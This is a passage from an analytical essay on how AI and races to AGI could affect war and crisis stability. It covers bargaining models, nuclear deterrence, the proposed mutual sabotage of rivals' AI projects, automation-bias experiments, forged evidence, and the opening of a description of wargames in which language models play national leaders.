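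Smooth progress in the technology could also have sudden military effects. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning depth, which is how many successive decisions ahead a system can reliably work out the consequences. Some military moves look attractive at first and turn out badly only several steps later. If only one side can plan that far ahead, it can set traps that its opponent cannot see. A steady rise in computing power would then produce a jump in what an army can do. Steady improvement in AI capabilities is therefore weak evidence that power between states will shift gradually.

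### Whether AGI could overcome nuclear retaliation

For nuclear powers, an abrupt shift matters most if it removes the threat of retaliation. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree with one another about whether that could happen and whether AGI could cause a war without it. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned their papers.

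James Fearon, who devised the bargaining model, argues that AGI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons only by enabling a successful disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and that neither is likely. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If a plan had 1,000 essential steps and each independently had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work would be only 37%. The defender can also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves by tossing a coin in private. No intelligence can predict the result of the toss without seeing the coin.

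Fearon thinks perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because a state can deliver nuclear weapons by other means. It could smuggle small devices into an enemy's cities or send them by underwater drone. Fearon notes that Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences.

Nuclear weapons affect the two-period example in two ways. First, nuclear retaliation increases an attacker's losses. If the declining state lost 1 from fighting instead of 0.1, war would be worth only 0.4 to it, and it would prefer a peace that gave it half of the first prize and nothing later. Second, a state that keeps its nuclear weapons doesn't become helpless when its rival's economy or army surges ahead. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion.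 If AGI cannot change that, states have less to fear from losing the race to AGI and less reason to attack to avoid losing.

Fearon's case is strongest against the claim that an attacker could be confident of escaping retaliation, and weaker against the fear that an attacker might gamble or believe its own simulations. Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed, and that the defender's efforts to restore its deterrent could bring an expensive and dangerous arms race. How quickly the defender could restore it would depend on politics and organisation. Bombs hidden in foreign cities might restore deterrence, but they would create new ways for a crisis to go wrong. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis or the early stages of a war.

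AGI could still matter in smaller wars. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear use, so the side that cares more about the outcome can hold out against a stronger opponent. Conventional strength counts for more when the territory matters less to the defender. Fearon's example is China using better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Claims that AI makes attack more tempting are therefore more plausible for limited seizures of territory than for the conquest of a nuclear power.

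Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, puts more weight on the speed of the race. He argues that a state could feel a strong need to strike, even on incomplete information, if it thought a rival was close to AI that could neutralise its nuclear deterrent. (He calls this a pre-emptive war, though it would be a preventive one.) The Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to set up channels for talking to each other, but Brundage expects AI to change the strategic situation within weeks or months. He also predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

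Brundage's evidence is mostly about companies. In some cases, AI developers have cut the time they allow for outside testing of new models from many months to days or weeks, and three leading developers say they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. This is good evidence that competition leads companies to cut corners, but weak evidence of whether governments would go to war. Brundage also observes that AI companies cannot yet stop skilled state hackers. In one respect this makes attack less tempting, since a government that can steal a rival's models has less reason to bomb the laboratory.

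Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, makes a similar point about China. Its leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. Mueller also insists that the danger depends on what leaders believe. Even if Fearon is right that no disarming strike would work, a leader who had never accepted his argument could still attack to prevent one. A real shift in power would not tempt anyone to attack if nobody noticed it. Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead to avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces, though he admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate.

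Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states cannot be sure of their rivals' progress or intentions. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If so, a faster race could be safer, provided that governments could follow one another's progress through published tests, computing power and similar signs.

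The two-period example supports this only in part. A declining state attacks if it puts the chance of a steep fall at 70%. If it could learn the truth first, it would attack only in the 70% of cases where the fall was real, so war would be less likely. But a state that puts the chance at 50% waits. If it learned the truth, it would attack half the time, so war would be more likely. Whether openness is stabilising therefore depends on what leaders feared beforehand and what they then discover. Kreps's argument for speed also depends heavily on openness, so a fast race in secret would not bring the benefit. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage.

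In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence also show why the race is dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, rivals have a strong motive to stop whoever is ahead. A government could answer this argument by showing that its rivals cannot attack effectively or would not notice in time. But if it tells its own public that AGI will bring dominance, it has to assume that its rivals will hear this too.

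### Models of the race

Technology races carry other dangers besides attack. In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Trager (2024) separates the risk that rivals will use force to prevent a shift in power from the risk that the technology itself will cause harm. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a RAND model that combines both risks into a single loss, and they use it to examine when states would choose to slow down.

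Two countries each choose a careful approach or an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and conflict between great powers. When its rival is careful, a country gains by accelerating if

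(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the extra benefit a country can expect from a better chance of being first. With invented values of *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, that benefit is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The table gives one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is 1 and when it is 2.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 |
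| Accelerates | Careful | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Careful | Accelerates | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 5 | 4 |

When the cost is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 6 by both being careful. When the cost is 2, a country prefers to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, but still accelerates if it expects its rival to accelerate. Agreement then becomes possible, but each side needs a way to check what the other is doing.

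Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose over many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development yields more in the meantime. With the invented numbers above, a shared cost of 1 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, careful development has to yield only about 0.07 more per round than breaking the agreement for cooperation to hold. At a 50% chance, it has to yield 0.6 more. If governments come to think that AGI is close, an agreement that held for years may therefore fail when it matters most.

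Countries in the model can't attack, so it can't show whether racing leads to war. It also assumes that both countries are in the same position and see the risks the same way, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds hostile action. In its basic game between the United States and China, cooperation would produce the most growth, but each side's best choice is to sabotage the other. Sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike worsen the outcome. Growing dangers to both countries could eventually make cooperation worthwhile.

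Repetition can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' game but adds to instability in Root's. Neither result measures how Washington or Beijing would behave. The models are more useful for identifying what an argument has to establish, such as how much a government thinks it would gain by coming first and whether it expects to share the harm if things go wrong.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

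In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat the incentive to sabotage as a possible source of stability. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through such a system, with anything from covert operations to physical damage. Knowing this, each state would hold back. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

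The analogy has an important limit because nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to punish an attack, while MAIM relies on a threat to attack a rival to stop it from developing something. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, but if it fails, the result is the preventive attack that other writers are trying to avoid.

For the threat to work, states have to notice a dangerous project in time and recognise it as dangerous. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives arguments on both sides. China has capable intelligence services and a strong interest in following American progress, and American AI projects are probably not secure enough to keep those services out. But influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong,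 China could watch the decisive project closely and still fail to see it as a threat.

Sabotage also has to do enough damage to deter. Mueller notes that the American AI industry is large, has many duplicated parts and belongs to several private companies, so it would be hard to make vulnerable even on purpose. Nuclear weapons deter because a few can do enormous harm, but it is unclear whether sabotaging a few data centres would do comparable harm.

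A threat to answer sabotage with sabotage may not deter a state that is losing. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who is glad to give up a rook for the opponent's queen. The point comes from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary on the MAIM proposal. Covert sabotage is even harder to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

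Sabotage is even more tempting when it takes few resources. In the two-period example, preventing the fall to 0.2 raises the value of peace from 1.1 to 1.6, a gain of 0.5. An act of sabotage with only a 10% chance of success is worth 0.05 on average, so a state would attempt it if the resources required were worth less than that. If the attempt also carried a 10% risk of a war that would lower the saboteur's payoff by 1, the expected loss would be 0.1 and the attempt would no longer make sense. The case for MAIM therefore depends on sabotage being safe enough for the threat to be credible, yet dangerous enough that states do not use it all the time.

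Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by describing a range of actions. A government could begin with something small and covert, and go further only if the rival's project continued. They also explain why the threat could be credible. A rival that gained unilateral dominance, or lost control of its AI, would endanger the saboteur too, so the saboteur would have its own reasons to act. Mueller accepts in general that some threats are believable because carrying them out is clearly in the interest of whoever makes them. But this answer is most convincing when the danger is obvious. In the ambiguous period that worries Kreps, the two sides could sincerely disagree about whether a project was a bid for dominance, and the victim could see a limited act of sabotage as the start of a larger attack.

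A clear rule might reduce that danger. Brundage would allow a coalition to threaten military action in extreme cases, but only against a state that had broken agreed and defined safety standards. Mueller warns that with an explicit limit, a rival also knows how close it can safely go.

Others would rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr calls MAIM a compelling idea that started a necessary debate, but he favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster however the technology develops. They would strengthen the AI industry against attack and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race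 or slow it.

These strategies conflict over sabotage, because MAIM works only if each side's AI remains vulnerable to it, while a resilience strategy tries to remove that vulnerability. A state that hardened its data centres would have less reason to fear an attack, but its rivals would lose their means of stopping it and might attack before the work was finished. The choice between the strategies depends largely on whether a successful bid for dominance is more likely than a mistaken attack on a project that would never have achieved it. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the mistaken attack deserves more attention.

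### Cheaper force

The claim that AI lowers the cost of war relies on lower costs narrowing the bargaining range, and it does not require any shift in power. If robotic weapons cut one side's cost from 0.1 to 0.05 in the earlier example, the range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.15.

Lower costs of war shrink the range of settlements that both states prefer to fighting, but they do not cause a war by themselves. Suppose state A thinks it would win with probability 0.69, while state B puts A's chance at 0.52. If war would cost each state 0.1 of the prize, A wants at least 0.59 and B will concede up to 0.62, so they can settle. If A's cost falls to 0.05, A wants at least 0.64, and the same disagreement now leads to war. To support a claim of this kind, an analyst has to show both that costs would fall and that the states have a disagreement, or an advantage in striking first, large enough to eliminate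 the remaining range of settlements.

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, the RAND dissertation that found no significant effect of robots on Russian public support for intervention, also contains a game-theoretic model of major powers confronting each other over a third country. RAND published the dissertation in July 2026, though its author submitted it in August 2023. In the model, autonomous weapons (military robots controlled by AI) can make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic costs or increasing the political benefits. None of these effects is guaranteed, but each would give America's competitors slightly more reason to use force.

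The three mechanisms need separate checks. Better prospects of success raise the risk of war, rather than just earning a state better terms, when its opponents doubt its new weapons or when the third country cannot give way without ceasing to exist. Lower economic costs directly narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Greater political benefits do much the same, because a leader who gains popularity by fighting has less to lose by refusing a deal. An army, a ruling party or an arms industry may also reward a leader for fighting.

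The dissertation recommends that the United States develop technology that improves its chances of success and lowers the cost of mobilising, in preference to technology that lowers the economic cost of fighting. Cheaper mobilisation would make a US promise to defend a third country more credible and so discourage an attack. AI that makes force cheaper for a defender could therefore help to keep the peace, and a claim that AI makes war cheaper has to specify whose costs fall. A drawback of the advice is that sending troops persuades a rival partly because only a determined government would pay so much to do it. If robots made the same deployment almost free, the rival might learn less from it about whether the United States would fight.

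Cheap weapons can also change what happens after the first clash. A government faces less pressure to retaliate when it loses an uncrewed aircraft than when it loses a pilot. Robotic forces could therefore lead to more small attacks but fewer large wars, in which case a count of incidents alone would overstate the danger. Large wars could instead become more likely if leaders came to treat attacks on machines as safe and misjudged which attack would lead their opponent to kill people in response.

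## Checking claims about time, information and machine advice

AI could change the course of a crisis by changing what leaders believe or how long they have to decide, even if it doesn't alter either side's strength or the losses from fighting. Such claims tend to come in opposing pairs. Faster warning might cut deliberation short or leave more time for it, and better analysis might correct a mistake or give leaders more reports than they can absorb. Both claims in a pair are usually plausible, so an analyst has to work out which conditions make one more likely than the other.

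### How long leaders have

A leader's thinking time is the time left before a deadline after staff have detected an event, interpreted it and reported it. If the deadline is 30 minutes away and the staff need 12 minutes, the leader has 18. If AI cuts the staff's work to 4 minutes, the leader has 26. But if the rival also uses AI to attack faster, and the deadline falls to 15 minutes, the leader has only 11. Anyone who claims that AI shortens decision time therefore has to show that it brings the deadline forward by more minutes than it saves the staff.

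The deadline depends partly on each side's forces. A state whose nuclear weapons would survive an attack can wait to find out whether a warning is true, but a state that might lose them has to decide sooner. On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), Michael Horowitz discusses the risks of "machine-speed" conflict and singles out states with unstable second-strike forces. The claim about lost time is therefore more convincing for a small, exposed arsenal than for one with missile submarines at sea.

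Leaders can also choose how to use any time AI saves. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), US Central Command reportedly used a decision-support system called Maven in the war with Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. This helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period, so much of the time saved seems to have gone into more strikes. But those commanders were already at war, and a president deciding whether to start one might use the extra hours differently.

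An exercise at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggested that AI might slow decisions down. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, asked a group of technology and regional experts to think through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and the reasons for its recommendations, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people in the room. They would also have had to work out whether AI was shaping China's moves. Such delay could make the United States lose the initiative, but it could also leave room for a settlement.

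The Carnegie exercise identifies a way for AI to slow a decision, but it can't show how often that would happen. The experts were encountering an imaginary AI assistant for the first time, and no second group handled the same crisis without it. Officials who had used such a tool every day for a year might not stop to question it.

A more accurate warning system would raise fewer false alarms, but its operators would find each alarm harder to dismiss. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, a Bulgarian summary of an article by Erin Dumbacher in *Foreign Affairs*, credits his judgement with averting a possible Soviet counterattack.

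Suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000. A warning system detects 99% of attacks, but it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the days without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is really under way is

0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.00999) = 9%.

If AI cuts the rate of false alarms to 0.1%, the chance that an alarm is real rises from 9% to about 50%. A leader who would retaliate after any alarm is then ten times less likely to do so by mistake. But a leader who would have waited at 9% may be willing to launch at 50%, when about half of all alarms are still false. Whether more accurate warning makes war less likely therefore depends on how leaders respond to more credible alarms.

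### Better analysis and too much of it

Better analysis might have helped in 1962, when American intelligence discounted the growing evidence of missiles in Cuba. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) collects arguments that AI could stabilise nuclear crises by detecting threats more reliably, making governments less likely to misread a rival's actions, helping leaders understand a rival's motives and limits, and letting them practise difficult decisions in simulations. Zatsepina replies that these benefits require transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have.

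That objection is strong against tools that rivals would have to share, such as AI for verifying an arms control agreement. It is weaker against AI that a government uses to check its own analysts. The CIA, for example, would not have needed Khrushchev's trust to reread its agents' reports. Zatsepina's other objection, which applies more widely, is that governments keep many nuclear near misses secret, so a model learns from an incomplete record and its users may not know what is missing.

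Slovic and Lin worry less about too little information than about too much, and about what people do with it even when it is true. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that a rival's mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official suspects, perhaps wrongly, that the rival is preparing to attack.

Slovic and Lin support this argument with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Respondents read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but could end sooner and without losing more troops by launching a nuclear strike on a major city. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. Support for the strike was 31.6% in the first group and 27.6% in the second. Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims.

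When the respondents later saw both strikes side by side, support for the one that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1%. But total support for the two nuclear options rose to 40%, mostly for the strike that would kill 100,000, which looked moderate by comparison.

An AI that drafts a list of military options could therefore move a leader towards using force without saying anything false. A human staff officer could do the same, and the experiment involved neither AI nor national leaders. To show that AI makes the problem worse, a researcher would have to find that AI's lists contain more extreme options than those of human staff, or that leaders examine AI's lists less carefully.

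### When two systems disagree

The bargaining model shows how estimates from rival AI systems could block a deal. Suppose state A's system puts A's chance of winning a war at 0.8, while state B's system puts it at 0.5. Fighting would inflict losses on each side worth 0.1 of the prize. A demands at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, but B will concede at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so no division of the prize satisfies both. A deal fails whenever A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, which are 0.2 here.

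The difference between the estimates blocks the deal, whether or not either estimate is accurate. If A's true chance were 0.5 and both systems put it at 0.8, A would want at least 0.7 and B would concede up to 0.9. They could settle, but on terms far too generous to A.

An accurate system can also prevent a deal. Suppose both governments believe that A has a 0.5 chance of winning, then A's new system correctly calculates the chance as 0.75. A now demands at least 0.65, but B, which has no such system, will still concede at most 0.6. Anyone who claims that better analysis will make crises more stable has to show that both sides will have it, or that the better-informed side can convince the other.

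Each side could learn something from the other's disagreement. If each government gives its rival's estimate a quarter of the weight, the earlier estimates of 0.8 and 0.5 change to 0.725 for A and 0.575 for B. A then demands at least 0.625 and B concedes up to 0.675, so a deal is possible again. But B has reason to suspect that A is exaggerating, and A might have to expose its war plan to prove otherwise, a difficulty Japan faced in 1904.

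AI could widen or narrow such disagreements. Two systems trained on the same public sources might agree, even if both were wrong, while systems trained on each side's secret tests and exercises might disagree. Zatsepina adds that rival states may build different ideas of deterrence into their systems. Russian doctrine uses "strategic deterrence" to mean a continuous effort to influence opponents, in peace and war, by military and other means. A Western system might therefore interpret a signal that Moscow meant as ordinary pressure as a step towards war.

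Zatsepina reasons from doctrine and makes no claim about what Russia has fielded. Human analysts can misread Russian doctrine too. AI would add to the danger if it hid an assumption about that doctrine inside a precise-looking number, or if it left no one time to question the number.

### Advice in the room

Groupthink happens when a close group converges on one view and stops examining the alternatives. Chivvis and Kavanagh think AI could counter it by proposing options that nobody had considered or by criticizing the plan a group prefers. It could also make groupthink worse. One of their experts compared having an AI adviser to having Henry Kissinger at the table, because a junior analyst might not dare to contradict it.

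They also expect ownership of these systems to matter, because the agencies with the most money will probably build the best ones, and the systems may reflect their developers' assumptions. If the Pentagon's system is better than the State Department's, leaders could give more weight to military options in a crisis. An AI adviser could therefore challenge a group's thinking and still bias its decisions.

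How much a group benefits from machine advice depends on whether its members trust the machine about as much as it deserves. People show automation bias when they accept a machine's output too readily, and algorithm aversion when they reject its advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. As an example of automation bias, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which three people died, partly because the Patriot air defence system misidentified aircraft and its operators tended to leave it on automated settings. Kahn and colleagues cite an example of algorithm aversion from 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

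### Testing automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to machine advice in a survey experiment on 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide from features such as wing shape whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback and then judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the picture hidden.

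After most of their answers, respondents received advice and could change their minds. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the survey described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random. In a control condition, respondents received no advice and could not change their answer.

People who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that people who learn a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that learning more corrects this.

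The pattern is suggestive, but a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. Respondents identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so it could be sensible to take advice from a system that appeared well tested. Only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly, so there are few respondents at the top of the knowledge scale. Horowitz and Kahn also describe the task as one for fairly junior military personnel, not for White House officials.

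Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. To measure automation bias directly, they used the easier rounds, in which people could see enough to check the AI's advice, and counted how often people switched to a wrong answer the AI had recommended. Cadets did so in 3.9% of these rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%, but these rounds include many in which the advice was right. Where it was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

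The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the survey described the source as extensively tested rather than still in testing. The young members of the public responded about equally to both descriptions. Whether the source was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets.

These results weaken the claim that soldiers will inevitably defer to machines. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may help, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of West Point's training from the kind of person who goes there. The cadets correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public, but adjusting for this did not remove the difference in automation bias. The two surveys were also three years apart, and many people first used AI chatbots during that time.

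Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is doubtful. They say they looked for rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI, so cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 of these rounds. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted them in only about 262, but the published count is 516. That count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as averse to algorithms.

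In both experiments, the algorithm only named a side. A language model can also give reasons, answer objections and write fluently, any of which might make its mistakes more persuasive. Better performance may add to the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people wrongly relied on automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for intelligence work, people will be least likely to catch an error from a system that has almost always been right.

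### Retaliating against a machine's mistake

Leaders also have to interpret what a rival's machines do. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg 2022) used survey experiments to test whether AI affects decisions in a crisis. According to a Cato Institute summary of this research, the participants were American national security practitioners, and the use of AI by either friendly or rival forces significantly affected their decisions. Chivvis and Kavanagh report that participants were more willing to retaliate when a rival's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved.

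Chivvis and Kavanagh think this supports their fear that leaders will treat a malfunction in a rival's AI as a deliberate act. In their Taiwan scenario, intelligence indicated that China had removed people from part of its decision-making. The experts found China's intentions very hard to interpret because they could not tell whether a person or a machine had chosen each move. But the participants in the experiment were responding to an accident. They may have blamed the rival for fielding an unreliable weapon without believing that the rival had meant to kill anyone.

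In a crisis, a government that fears its rival will mistake accidental deaths for an attack can call to explain. An explanation is less useful if the rival already accepts that the deaths were accidental but is angry that a machine was in a position to cause them. Compensation, or a promise to withdraw the weapon, might then do more to prevent retaliation.

### Forged evidence

Forged evidence could provoke leaders to act or make them doubt everything. Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts considered a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Such a video could immediately put pressure on congressional leaders to demand a tougher response. Even if officials soon proved it false, the public's demands might be too strong to resist.

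The opposite danger is that leaders will dismiss real evidence. If an American aircraft photographed missile sites in Cuba today, Washington would have to persuade its allies, and perhaps some of its own officials, that the pictures were genuine. Moscow could call them fakes. A state with something to hide would benefit from this doubt even if it never forged anything.

Convincing forgeries have already circulated in wartime. According to Dnes.bg, a fake video in 2022 showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and another in 2023 led people to believe that Vladimir Putin had announced full mobilisation. Ukraine kept fighting after the Zelensky video, so a forgery can spread widely without achieving its apparent purpose.

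Governments can check a video using satellite images, intercepted messages or a telephone call, so the danger of a forgery depends on whether they can finish checking before a leader has to decide. Some forgeries may also reach leaders before any analyst sees them. Dumbacher points out that President Donald Trump and many of his close advisers have reposted deepfakes on social media.

The false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 shows that a mistake can be more persuasive than a forgery. Officials have learned to distrust sensational videos, but Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that they treated this report as regular intelligence and found out that AI had helped produce it only when they reviewed it. Officials also told CNN that the US government had no single standard for checking AI-produced information. If the report had been labeled to show what AI contributed, officials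 might have checked it sooner.

### What governments use now

As of late 2026, there is strong public evidence that the American military uses AI in planning, intelligence and targeting. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to adopt AI faster and make AI tools available across the department. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* recounts that Hegseth later said the armed forces were using "every tool of AI" against Iran. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp describe the Pentagon's priorities for AI as planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They think AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat", though some work continues, including on the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks.

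Some of the evidence concerns AI other than language models. Maven combines data from many sources with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to help people identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. That is good evidence that AI saves labour in targeting, but weak evidence about how a chatbot would advise a president.

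A smaller staff may also leave fewer people to catch mistakes. The Decoder reported that the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note identifying one of them as a school. Jack Shanahan told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had declined over two decades and that by 2017 it was hard to find people to do the work. If he is right, the shortage of human checkers began before the latest AI tools arrived.

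There is much less public evidence of AI advising heads of government on whether to go to war. In January 2026 Erskine and Miller called the spread of AI into such decisions speculative, although they expected it soon. They distinguished this direct role from indirect influence, which already exists because intelligence agencies use AI to collect and analyse the material leaders rely on. Accounts of the Iran war describe AI helping the armed forces fight, but not a model advising the president on whether to start the war.

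The lack of public evidence that AI advice influences crisis decisions is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because governments keep crisis discussions secret. Indirect influence is also hard to trace. A president could read a briefing written entirely by people without knowing that one of its main findings came from a chatbot.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did so at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022. In September 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding document calling human control "especially crucial" in these decisions. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should control such decisions. Erskine and Miller, who list these commitments, see very little inclination anywhere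 to fully automate the decision to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, describe the agreement with China as only a starting point.

A government might still gain by breaking such a promise, or by seeming to. In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment, an automated Russian threat was more effective than one under human control. According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, the automated threat made members of the public over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and members of parliament about 9% more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence. Most respondents did not change their position. Even so, a government could try to frighten its rivals by falsely claiming to have an automated system.

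Keeping the promise would not settle how much AI influences the decision. Even the Soviet Union's Dead Hand left the final choice to a person. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system monitored for signs of a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a more junior officer. It would therefore have determined who made the choice and shaped what that officer believed.

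American policy requires a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, according to the 2024 guidance that Erskine and Miller quote. This appears to cover intelligence as well as launch orders, but it doesn't specify what the human has to do. People were involved at every stage of the Chinese ship incident, but this prevented a boarding only when officials went back to the original intelligence.

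A president who can reject any recommendation may still depend on software to select which 3 of 20 reports to show, rank the possible responses and estimate how likely an attack is. Overruling the software could also be politically dangerous, because a president who waited after a warning of an attack would be blamed if the warning proved correct.

An exercise could measure the extent of this influence. Researchers could give similar groups of officials good advice, bad advice or none, and record how their decisions differed. They could also vary the time available and whether the officials could see the original evidence. If most groups followed bad advice whenever time was short, a rule that a person must give the final order would offer little protection against the machine's mistakes.

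## Weighing experiments in which language models play national leaders

Exercises with real officials are slow and expensive, so several research groups have had language models play the leaders instead. A model can play the same crisis hundreds of times for little money, and it writes out a reason for every move. Reports on these experiments tend to lead with nuclear strikes, but how to interpret those strikes depends on what the researchers told the model, which actions they allowed and how they counted the results.

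### How a simulated crisis works

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiment of this kind, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight copies of one language model each lead a fictional country named after a colour. Each copy receives a text prompt that describes each country's history and aims, lists the available actions and includes a warning that they will have real consequences. Some of the aims conflict. Orange, for instance, wants to recover its historic borders "by all available means".

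Each simulation covers 14 days, with one turn per day. On each turn, the model playing each country writes private reasoning, picks up to three of 27 possible actions and can send any number of messages. The actions range from peace talks to cyberattacks, invasion and full nuclear attack. All the countries move at once, and a separate model then summarises the consequences. The researchers have to supply the players' memory by adding past actions and summaries to each new prompt.

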